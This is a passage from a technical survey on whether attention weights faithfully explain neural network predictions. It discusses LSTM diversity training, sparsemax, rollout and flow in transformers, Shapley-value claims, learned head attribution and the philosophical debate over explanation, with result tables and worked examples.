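| Anaemia | 92.4 (22.4) | 92.8 (22.2) | 91.3 (27.6) | 89.7 (37.7) |

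Tying made the predictions depend more on the attention weights for all five datasets, and lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points. Appending the embedding made little difference except on the hockey and baseball posts. This is probably because appending adds information about a hidden state's own word without removing information about other words.

Tutek and Šnajder also passed each hidden state through the output layer separately. For one SST sentence, the ordinary network gave nearly every word about the same probability as the whole sentence. No single word could then have much influence under the removal formula. With tying, the probabilities for neutral words moved closer to 0.5, so fewer hidden states could produce the prediction alone.

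If shuffling the attention weights hurts a network's performance, the weights matter, but this doesn't show that the largest ones are on the right words. Tutek and Šnajder wrote that settling that question would require datasets with marked evidence, and that their methods were not foolproof. The benefits were also less consistent in deeper networks. On IMDB, shuffling a tied network's attention weights lowered its score by 43.3 points with one LSTM layer, but by only 21.3 points with three. They considered their tests on deeper networks preliminary.

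### Hidden states that resemble one another

The attention weights make little difference when the hidden states are nearly identical. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states:

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j.$$

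A conicity near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction. The LSTM's conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 on every dataset, while vectors pointing in random directions had a conicity between 0.02 and 0.30.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways to make the hidden states more diverse. The Diversity LSTM adds conicity to the training loss. The stricter Orthogonal LSTM removes the part of each new hidden state that points in the average direction of the earlier ones.

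The table compares the ordinary LSTM with the Diversity LSTM. The last column gives Pearson's coefficient between attention weights and gradients.

| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.8 → 80.0 | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| IMDB | 0.69 → 0.08 | 89.5 → 88.5 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.50 → 0.05 | 93.7 → 92.9 | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 → 0.08 | 92.3 → 92.0 | 0.65 → 0.76 |
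| Quora question pairs | 0.59 → 0.04 | 78.7 → 78.4 | 0.19 → 0.58 |
| bAbI, two statements | 0.48 → 0.05 | 40.1 → 40.2 | 0.16 → 0.70 |
| CNN questions | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.1 → 58.2 | 0.58 → 0.75 |
| SNLI | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 0.58 → 0.51 |

Agreement with gradients improved on every dataset except SNLI. The network's accuracy usually fell only slightly, but it dropped by almost five percentage points on the CNN questions. The Orthogonal LSTM's accuracy fell by nearly nine points on those questions but rose by 16 on the bAbI questions that need two statements.

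More direct tests gave similar results. Shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions of both new networks much more than those of the ordinary LSTM. When Mohankumar and colleagues removed hidden states in order of attention, the new networks' decisions also flipped sooner. The Quora pairs were a partial exception, perhaps because a network needs to read both questions in full to tell whether they mean the same thing.

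On Yelp reviews, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6 per cent of its attention to punctuation, which made up only 11 per cent of the tokens. The Diversity LSTM gave punctuation 3.1 per cent. Annotators comparing heatmaps also preferred the Diversity LSTM's in 72 per cent of Yelp reviews and 62 per cent of SNLI examples. Their preferences show only that its weights looked more plausible, but the shuffling and removal tests suggest that the weights also became more faithful.

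Conicity is only a rough guide to whether attention matters, because it ignores the length of the vectors and the direction the output layer uses. Two hidden states that point in the same direction can have different scores if one is longer, and two at right angles can have the same score. For example, the diabetes data have a conicity of 0.61, higher than the 0.46 for anaemia, yet attention weights strongly affect positive diabetes predictions.

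### Weights without a sign

Liu and colleagues' violation test showed that attention weights often mislead because they have no sign, so they can't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. Making the hidden states more diverse or tying them to their words doesn't solve this, because the weights still come from a softmax, which only produces positive values.

The missing sign has to come from the rest of the network. Multiplying each weight by its hidden state's score gives a sign, but it can be the wrong one for the effect of removing the word. In the three-word review, the first word's product is +0.84, yet removing that word raises the score. The gap $v_i - V$ always gives the correct sign for removal at the attention step.

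With more than two classes, a single positive or negative sign per word can't describe its influence either. The output layer scores each hidden state separately for every class, so a word can have the same attention weight throughout but support one class and oppose another.

### Attention as a gate or a signal

In a single-text classifier, which uses the same query for every input, a word's score before the softmax depends only on its own hidden state. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) shows that attention then works like a gate, a learned factor that scales each hidden state up or down. A word affects the output only through the product of its weight and its hidden state. A weight of 0.7 on a hidden-state value of 1.2 contributes as much as a weight of 0.35 on a value of 2.4, so a network can lower a word's weight and enlarge its hidden state without changing the word's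 contribution.

A gate that is almost closed limits what its hidden state can contribute, so the 2019 paper goes too far when it concludes that weights in single-text classifiers do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. However, its experiments show that the rest of the network can compensate for different weights, since changing the weights only after training reduced performance more than also using the changed weights during training. The paper's argument also doesn't apply to pairs of texts, where the weights on one text depend on the other.

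The pattern of attention weights can also pass on information. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, called this a combinatorial shortcut. For example, a network might attend to a full stop whenever a film review is positive and to a comma whenever it is negative. The output layer could then recognise the label from the punctuation mark, although neither mark is evidence about the film. Removing the highlighted mark would change the prediction, so an erasure test at the attention step would wrongly suggest that the heatmap is a good explanation.

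Such shortcuts could explain why networks sometimes attend strongly to commas, full stops and the markers that separate texts. Bai and colleagues designed an experiment that demonstrated the effect. They also proposed two methods to reduce it and found that these made attention more interpretable.

### Sparse attention

A heatmap is easier to read if most of the weights are exactly zero. The softmax cannot produce such weights, but sparsemax can. It chooses the set of non-negative weights $p$, summing to one, that is closest to the scores $s$:

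$$\text{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_p \lVert p - s \rVert^2.$$

Sparsemax turns the three-word review's attention scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 into weights of 1, 0 and 0. The total score falls only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.2. Only one hidden state now reaches the output layer, but that state may still contain information about the other two words.

Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse attention would help readers find a small set of influential words. They used LSTMs and transformers on IMDB, SST and the hockey and baseball posts, and varied the sparsity with an adjustable version of sparsemax. Influence remained widely spread across the input words in all these networks. On IMDB, sparser attention also correlated less well with gradients and leave-one-out. They concluded that there was no good reason to think sparsity makes attention more interpretable, and that sparsity might make it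 less interpretable.

The evidence that sparsity fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Meister and colleagues used a version of Kendall's coefficient that adjusts for ties but cannot reach 1 when only one ranking has them. Suppose that ten words in a 179-word review have different positive weights and the rest have zero. Even if the gradient ranking is fully consistent with this order, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.33. Some of the fall in correlation could therefore come from the tied zeros.

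Another result seems to conflict with their interpretation. They reported negative correlations between the sparsity setting and the entropy of word importance, and concluded that importance became more spread out as attention became sparser. By their definition, a higher setting makes attention sparser, so a negative correlation would mean that importance became more concentrated. They also cited a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention was more useful for explaining decisions.

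Wen and colleagues found that larger differences between attention weights usually improved the match between attention and informative hidden states. This is compatible with Meister and colleagues' main result, because attention can select hidden states better without identifying the right words. *SPEAR* (2026) is less drastic than sparsemax. It adds training terms that control how concentrated and smooth the weights are. These properties make attention easier to read but don't ensure that it is faithful.

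### Training attention to pass a test or match a mask

Developers can train for explanations that score well on a test of faithfulness, instead of changing the hidden states or the softmax. In *IvRA*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024) did this with the language models Electra, Llama-2-7b and GPT-2. They used comprehensiveness and sufficiency as training objectives, training a separate model for each objective.

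Each cell of the table gives Electra's results on film reviews (IMDb), sentence pairs (SNLI) and questions (SQuAD), in that order.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention averaged over all layers | 0.115, 0.099, 0.018 | 0.157, 0.514, 0.620 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.148, 0.175, 0.092 | 0.147, 0.566, 0.622 |
| LIME | 0.139, 0.179, 0.087 | 0.131, 0.401, 0.531 |
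| IvRA with softmax | 0.323, 0.427, 0.126 | 0.132, 0.364, 0.589 |
| IvRA with sparsemax | 0.273, 0.360, 0.111 | 0.040, 0.220, 0.459 |

IvRA did best on both criteria. Sparsemax improved sufficiency but lowered comprehensiveness, perhaps because it leaves out words that provide additional evidence. Whether sparsity helps therefore depends partly on what the explanation is for.

These gains are hard to compare with those of LIME or integrated gradients, which weren't trained on the criteria. Such training could make a model rely more on the highlighted words, or it could only teach the model to respond in the desired way when words are missing. IvRA also computes its scores with extra learned parameters that combine queries and keys from all heads and layers. Its success doesn't show that the model's original attention weights were faithful.

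Developers can also train attention to match evidence that people have marked. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) penalized differences between a model's attention weights and the words annotators had highlighted. They tested four small transformers on 14 tasks, including classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and recognizing names. The results were inconsistent across tasks and models, although the penalty improved BERT's performance when the test texts covered different topics from the training texts. The experiment measured classification performance, so it doesn't show whether the attention weights became more faithful. A model could learn to give the marked words large weights and still base its predictions on other words.

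Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, measured faithfulness as well as agreement with human marks, using images. What they call attention is a Grad-CAM heatmap, which comes from the gradients of a class score with respect to the network's internal feature maps. It is a post-hoc explanation, and its values are not softmax weights. CAMAL uses outlines of the relevant object and adds the following term to the training loss:

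$$\lambda(\beta - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the average heatmap value inside the outline, $\beta$ is the average outside it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term.

Hundal and colleagues trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers. They compared CAMAL with similar training that used approximate regions from CLIP, a model that links images and text. The overlap between heatmap and object was 34 to 81 per cent with CAMAL and 2 to 13 per cent with the approximate regions.

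The researchers tested faithfulness by blanking out pixels in order of their heatmap values and recording the network's confidence in its prediction. The area under the confidence curve was 39 per cent lower with CAMAL, which means confidence fell faster. When they instead restored pixels to a blank image in the same order, the area was 35.3 per cent higher. Together, the results suggest that CAMAL's networks rely more on the highlighted regions. However, each heatmap belonged to a different trained network, so part of the difference may come from how those networks respond to blank pixels.

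Better agreement with human marks doesn't always bring such gains. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied a network that classifies brain tumours in MRI scans. They trained the network so that flipping or cropping an image would change the Grad-CAM heatmap in the same way, without showing the network where the tumours were.

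| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest heatmap value lies inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of total heatmap value inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Confidence as pixels are restored (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Confidence as pixels are removed (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Effect of removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

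The heatmaps agreed better with the tumour outlines, but their results improved on one test of faithfulness, worsened on another and tied on the third. The study used one dataset, one network design and one random seed, and its training method differed from CAMAL's. Earlier research had shown that a network can predict the tumour type in these scans from areas outside the tumour, so a faithful heatmap might sometimes have to highlight those areas.

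## Reading attention in models with many layers and heads

In a transformer, a large attention weight on a position does not necessarily mean that the word at that position matters much, because earlier layers have already mixed information between positions. Researchers have therefore tried to trace attention back through all the layers to the input words. Methods that use attention weights alone have given mixed results. The methods that best predict the effect of removing words also use gradients, or learn which heads to rely on from trial removals.

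### Why single-layer results do not carry over

Most experiments in the 2019 debate used a classifier with one attention weight per word. A transformer has many tables of weights to combine, one for each head (BERT has 144), and its residual connections let a position keep its own content even if its attention weight on itself is zero.

The removal formula for a single attention step still gives the change in one head's output, but not the change in the prediction, because later layers process that output further.

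Information mixing between words is easier to trace in a transformer than in an LSTM, whose encoder mixes words without using attention. A transformer moves information between positions only through attention, so the weights in its earlier layers show at least roughly where the content of each position came from.

### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to use this record. The simpler one, attention rollout, treats each weight as the share of information one position receives from another. It has three steps.

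1. Average the attention tables of all heads in layer $l$ to get $\bar A^{(l)}$.
2. Average the result with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This represents the residual connection.
3. Multiply the tables of all $L$ layers.

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}.$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of final position $i$ that rollout traces to input token $j$. Each row sums to one.

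Suppose that a transformer has two layers and reads two tokens, and that its averaged attention weights are

$$\bar A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging each table with the identity matrix and multiplying gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.36 \\ 0.48 & 0.52 \end{pmatrix}.$$

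If the output layer uses only the first position, the relevant last-layer attention weights are 0.8 for the second position and 0.2 for the first. Rollout instead attributes 64 per cent to the first token. Of this, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 stays in the first position throughout, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 passes through the second position and back.

Some versions, such as the formula in *GMAR* (2025), add the identity matrix without halving. This multiplies every entry by $2^L$ and leaves the ranking unchanged. The equal split between attention and the residual connection is still an assumption, since either part may be much larger in a real layer. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the output layer. Its scores are therefore the same whichever class they are meant to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points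 out.

### Attention flow

The second method, attention flow, treats the entries of $\hat A^{(l)}$ as the capacities of pipes between neighbouring layers. A token's score is the maximum flow that can pass between it and the chosen final position, given that whatever enters an intermediate position must also leave it.

A route's narrowest pipe sets its flow, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route. In the example, two routes lead to the first token. One has capacities 0.6 and 0.8 and carries 0.6, and the other has capacities 0.4 and 0.4 and carries 0.4, so the token's score is 1.0. The routes to the second token carry 0.2 and 0.4, so its score is 0.6. Flow scores need not sum to one.

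Flow takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

They tested both methods on a small transformer with six layers of eight heads. Given the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", the model predicted with 96 per cent accuracy whether the next verb should be singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced the word with an "unknown" symbol and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average Spearman coefficient between these changes and the scores for a special classification token. The output layer uses this token's final vector.

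| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of that layer | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the example sentences shown, the raw weights were almost uniform above the third layer. Rollout and flow were far better than the last layer's raw weights, but barely better than the first layer's. In the first layer, each position still holds a single word, so the raw weights refer to words.

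The improvement almost disappeared on a larger pretrained model. For DistilBERT on SST-2 sentences, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. These results come from only 100 sentences, but they give little reason to trust any of the three methods.

### Rollout in deep models and decoders

Adding layers makes the rows of the rollout table more alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between two rows:

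$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|.$$

It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no tokens in common. In the two-token example, it is 0.4 for each layer and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the whole rollout.

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The models were about equally accurate at every depth. The coefficient of the average rollout table was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.012 with 7 and 0.0000015 with 20. In the deepest models, rollout therefore attributes almost the same mixture of inputs to every position and can't show how positions differ.

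The shared mixture does depend on training, since it was clearly uneven in trained models but nearly uniform in models with random parameters. It was still a poor guide to importance. Rollout and an approximation of SHAP shared on average 50 to 78 per cent of their six highest-ranked measurements, depending on depth, but the correlation between their full rankings was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues present rollout as a way to study how attention spreads information through a network, not as a faithful explanation of its predictions.

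Rollout is also biased towards the first token in decoders, the type of transformer used in most large language models. Each position in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first position can therefore attend only to itself, so rollout moves weight to it in every layer and never moves any back. Suppose the second token gives half its attention to the first in every layer. Rollout averages the attention weights with the identity matrix, so the second token keeps 0.75 of its own content per layer. After 12 layers its share is $0.75^{12} \approx 0.03$, and rollout assigns the other 97 per cent to the first token, whatever the two words are. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and advised correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

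*AtMan* (2023) compared rollout on generative decoders with its own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and records the effect on the output. On questions from SQuAD, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the other method. On images, rollout scored 43.6 and the other method scored 65.5. Rollout also produced large false highlights on the last two image patches. This version of rollout did not use the model's output probabilities.

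### Attention flow and Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, gave a theoretical reason to prefer flow. They argued that flows are Shapley values if the tokens all come from the same layer and the payoff, the quantity divided among them, is the total flow, but that attention weights, rollout and leave-one-out are not Shapley values for any payoff, except in special cases.

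Their proof calculates the maximum flow once for the whole network and assumes that, because tokens in the same layer aren't directly connected, blocking one leaves the flow through the others unchanged. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Two tokens each have a connection of capacity 0.5 to the same position, which can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone adds 0.5 to the total flow, but once one is included, the other adds nothing. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 0.25, although a maximum-flow algorithm may assign the whole 0.5 to one of them.

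The earlier two-token example has the same problem. The total flow to the first position cannot exceed 1.0, and a single calculation for both tokens can reach that maximum by assigning anything from 0.4 to 1.0 to the first token and the remainder to the second.

| Method | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention weights | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Flow, calculated separately for each token | 1.0 | 0.6 |
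| Flow, calculated once for both tokens | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Shapley values of the total flow | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Metzger and colleagues repaired the claim by calculating a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. This makes the flows Shapley values, but Metzger and colleagues called their own result trivial.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, kept the single calculation and made its answer unique. They added a penalty, called a log barrier, that grows without limit as the flow $f_e$ in any pipe approaches zero or the pipe's capacity $u_e$:

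$$-\mu \sum_e \big[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is a small positive number. They proved that the resulting flows are Shapley values, again for a payoff that adds up the flows of a group's members.

If a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores, any list of scores consists of Shapley values, because each member always adds exactly its own score. This includes a single row of attention weights. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention weights are not Shapley values, but they use a different payoff, based on the attention that a group's members give out. None of these payoffs is the model's prediction, so the proofs show only that the scores divide a quantity of attention consistently, not that attention flow explains the prediction.

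### Weighting by value vectors and gradients

Other methods correct the weights with more information from the network. In a single head, position $j$ adds the vector $a_{ij} v_j$ to the output at position $i$. Norm-based analysis scores the position by the length of this vector, $a_{ij} \lVert v_j \rVert$. A position with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 3 therefore scores 0.6, higher than the 0.3 for a position with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.5. Karimi and Rezaeian (2026) describe the approach this way in *Explainability in transformer-based models* and caution that the weights alone may not be faithful.

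Including vector lengths improved the correlation with word influence in Maiorca and colleagues' comparison. But length doesn't capture direction, and two long vectors can cancel each other if they point in opposite directions.

Gradients connect the weights to a particular prediction. A common formula multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of $y_k$, the model's score for class $k$, with respect to that weight. It replaces negative derivatives with zero and averages over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

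$$M_k = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l,h} A^{(l,h)} \odot \max\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial A^{(l,h)}},\, 0\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Unlike rollout, this gives different scores for different classes. Dropping the negative derivatives means that it can't show evidence against a class.

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) used $M_k$ to define payoffs for Shapley values and tested the results on BERT classifiers. The table gives average comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

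| Explanation | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention summed over all layers and heads | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Attention from the classification token only | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention from the classification token × positive gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.156 |

Restricting attention to the classification token made a large difference, and then adding gradients brought the scores close to SHAP's or above them. The gradient version also takes much less computation than SHAP.

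The Shapley calculation contributed nothing to the successful version. Its payoff is a plain sum, so the Shapley values equal the original gradient-weighted scores up to a constant factor, as Eggen and colleagues note. Payoffs based on attention between pairs of tokens give values that differ from the original scores, but they had lower comprehensiveness. On short SST-2 sentences, exact Shapley values of the model's own output reached 0.301, compared with 0.209 for the best attention-based method, so even corrected attention missed some of what the model used.

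Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that using gradients similarly improved attention flow. The table gives their comprehensiveness results, averaged over cut-offs from 10 to 90 per cent of each text.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow with log barrier | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
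| Same flow, attention × positive gradient | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, so tracing attention through the layers does not reliably improve it. Flow without gradients modestly beat raw attention on four datasets. The gradient version scored best of all 14 methods on every dataset except Yelp, but its lead over integrated gradients was large only on IMDb.

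### Learning which heads to rely on in large language models

Users of a language model may want to know which parts of a prompt influenced a sentence in its answer. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and averaging them treats a head that retrieves facts the same as one that follows punctuation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned one coefficient for each head. The influence score of a source $s$, which may be a token or a sentence, is

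$$\tau_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, \text{Attn}_{lh}(s).$$

Here $\text{Attn}_{lh}(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence, and $\theta_{lh}$ is the head's coefficient. Their method, AT2, learns the coefficients as follows.

1. Generate answers to 2,000 training prompts.
2. For each prompt, hide a random selection of tokens, each with probability one half, by blocking all attention to them. Record the new probability of the original sentence, and repeat this 32 times.
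3. Choose coefficients so that the summed scores of the tokens left visible correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, after converting these to log-odds.
4. Use the same coefficients for new prompts, without hiding anything.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. The researchers tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, using 400 examples from each. They also used a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model to see which parts of the prompt and of its written reasoning influenced its final answers.

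One test hid the five highest-scoring sources and measured the fall in the log-probability of the generated sentence. Another hid random groups of sources and checked whether their scores predicted the effect. AT2 consistently did better than average attention and a gradient measure. It did about as well as a method that, much like LIME, fits a separate linear model to each sentence. That method took at least 32 additional runs for each sentence, while AT2, once trained, took less than half the time of a single run. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

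Averaging attention can fail when heads attend to different words. For example, when asked for the distance of a football player's shortest field goal, Phi-3.5-mini answered 21 yards and then listed all three of the player's field goals. One head in its nineteenth layer attended strongly to the three distances in the match report, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. The token with the highest average attention seemed arbitrary.

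AT2 supports attention as an explanation only after a small correction. It scores a new text with a weighted sum of raw attention, using no gradients or value vectors. Some heads' attention weights therefore contain reliable information about influence, although identifying those heads required removal experiments. The useful heads differed between models. The large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini and spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B.

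Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve a model's answers to HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two passages hidden among irrelevant ones. They kept only the highest-scoring passages of the prompt and asked the model again. But AT2 adds up separate scores, so it can't represent interactions between features, such as two passages that each contain the full answer.

### Intervening on heads

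Removal experiments can also target heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that a picture of a head's attention can suggest what the head does, but only changing the head can show whether the model depends on it. The basic test sets a head's output to zero and measures how much worse the model performs. A milder version replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which is less likely to produce internal vectors that did not occur in training.

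Researchers can also strengthen or reverse a head's output. Kadem and Zheng describe work by Basile and colleagues (2025), who identified heads associated with particular subjects. Reversing the heads for colour made an image-captioning model omit colours from its captions. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output by 34 to 51 per cent, much more than suppressing random heads.

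This is good evidence that some heads have specific functions, but it doesn't support reading their attention weights as explanations. Silencing a head removes both its attention weights and its value vectors, so the effect doesn't show whether the words it attended to most were the ones that mattered. Establishing that would require a separate erasure test inside the head.

A small effect from silencing a head is also hard to interpret, because other heads may take over, and two heads that do the same job can each seem unimportant until both are silenced. Some heads have several functions, so silencing one disrupts unrelated abilities at once. Testing every head separately takes one set of runs per head, so most such studies have used models the size of BERT or GPT-2.

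## What attention would have to show to count as an explanation

Researchers can agree on what an experiment found but disagree about whether attention explains a prediction, because they expect different things of an explanation. Some require it to be the only one possible, or to identify a cause. Others ask whether it suits a developer's purpose or helps people understand the model. Attention weights can be one explanation among several, and researchers can test their causal effect, despite a philosophical argument that they can't. But other methods are often better for finding which inputs mattered, and there is little evidence that heatmaps help people understand a model.

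### Whether an explanation must be unique

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, moving it to very different words should change the prediction. When they tried alternative weights, the prediction often didn't change. They regarded these weights as equally plausible explanations, and concluded that nobody can say the network made its prediction because it attended to particular words.

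In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Other weights might have worked, but the network computed one particular set, and that explanation isn't false just because another exists.

Wiegreffe and Pinter added that the answer depends on what "explanation" means. If it means a plausible justification, several can coexist, and the test is whether people find them convincing. If it means that a person understands how the whole model gets from its inputs to its output, they accepted that it is reasonable to require a unique explanation. Jain and Wallace conceded that attention might show enough reasons for a prediction without showing all of them, which they thought acceptable in some situations and a problem in others. They still preferred a model that highlights every plausible explanation.

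The two views support different conclusions from the same heatmap. Suppose a model reads the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." and puts nearly all its attention on "great". If a heatmap only has to show one sufficient reason, this one may be correct, but a reader can't conclude that "liked" played no part or that the prediction would change without "great". If a heatmap has to show every reason, this one is wrong because it leaves out "liked". One sufficient reason may be enough for a hospital employee checking that some passage supports a billing code, but not for an auditor checking that a lender's model ignored an applicant's sex, because the model could have used the applicant's sex as well as the acceptable reason the heatmap shows.

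Naim and Asher defended uniqueness with a counterfactual definition, under which something explains a prediction faithfully only if the prediction would have been different without it. When very different weights give the same prediction, the original weights fail this test. They thought this failure might be harmless in text classification, where the evidence is often redundant.

This defence doesn't cover Jain and Wallace's main example, in which attention moved from "waste" to "was". "Was" is not a second reason to think the film is bad. The LSTM had probably mixed the reviewer's opinion into the hidden state for "was", which allowed it to replace "waste". Unique weights would not fix this weak link between hidden states and words. In a two-word text whose hidden states have different scores, only one set of weights gives a particular total, but the heatmap will still mislead if the first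 hidden state mostly contains information about the second word.

The same question also arises in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal computations of neural networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) urges researchers to consider whether explanations of these computations must be unique. Its suggestions include stricter causal criteria and a clear statement of each explanation's practical goal.

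### Whether researchers can isolate the effect of attention

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argued in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that attention weights can't provide causal explanations at all. Their argument relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation and has four steps.

1. A causal explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if the cause had been different.
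2. Establishing this takes a surgical intervention, which changes the supposed cause and holds the other relevant variables fixed.
3. Attention weights are only one part of a network. They depend on earlier layers, which also affect the prediction.
4. Researchers who change the weights therefore can't hold everything else fixed, so they can't establish a causal link between attention and the prediction.

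The last step is doubtful. Grimsley and colleagues illustrated surgical intervention with three variables, where A affects B and C, and B also affects C. Attention fits this diagram well because the hidden states (A) determine the weights (B), and both determine the prediction (C). Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment changed B while keeping A fixed, which is a surgical intervention on the weights.

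The context vector does change, but only because the weights affect the prediction through it. Grimsley and colleagues seem to rule out such cases. In a second diagram, D affects H only through other variables, and they argue that nobody can hold all of those fixed and still change H by changing D. Taken strictly, this requirement would exclude most causal explanations. A light switch affects a bulb only through the current in a wire, and nobody has to hold the current fixed to show that the switch works.

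Grimsley and colleagues also objected that changing the weights doesn't change the output smoothly, especially in classification. But in the single-step classifier, the probability is a smooth function of the weights, and only the final label changes abruptly.

Researchers can control the weights in transformers as well. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a procedure that runs a model twice on the same text. In the first run, the researchers record every head's attention weights. In the second, they silence one or more heads but make the model reuse the recorded weights, so silencing a head can change the value vectors in later layers but not the attention weights. *Mechanistic?* (2024) makes the general point that neural networks, unlike the human brain, allow rigorous study because researchers can intervene on them causally.

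Grimsley and colleagues believed that their argument strengthened Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to separating the weights from the network that learned them. But isolating the effect of the weights conflicts with keeping them tied to that network. Changing the weights while holding the hidden states fixed isolates their effect, but it can create a combination of weights and hidden states that the network would never compute. Retraining the network avoids this problem but changes the hidden states too.

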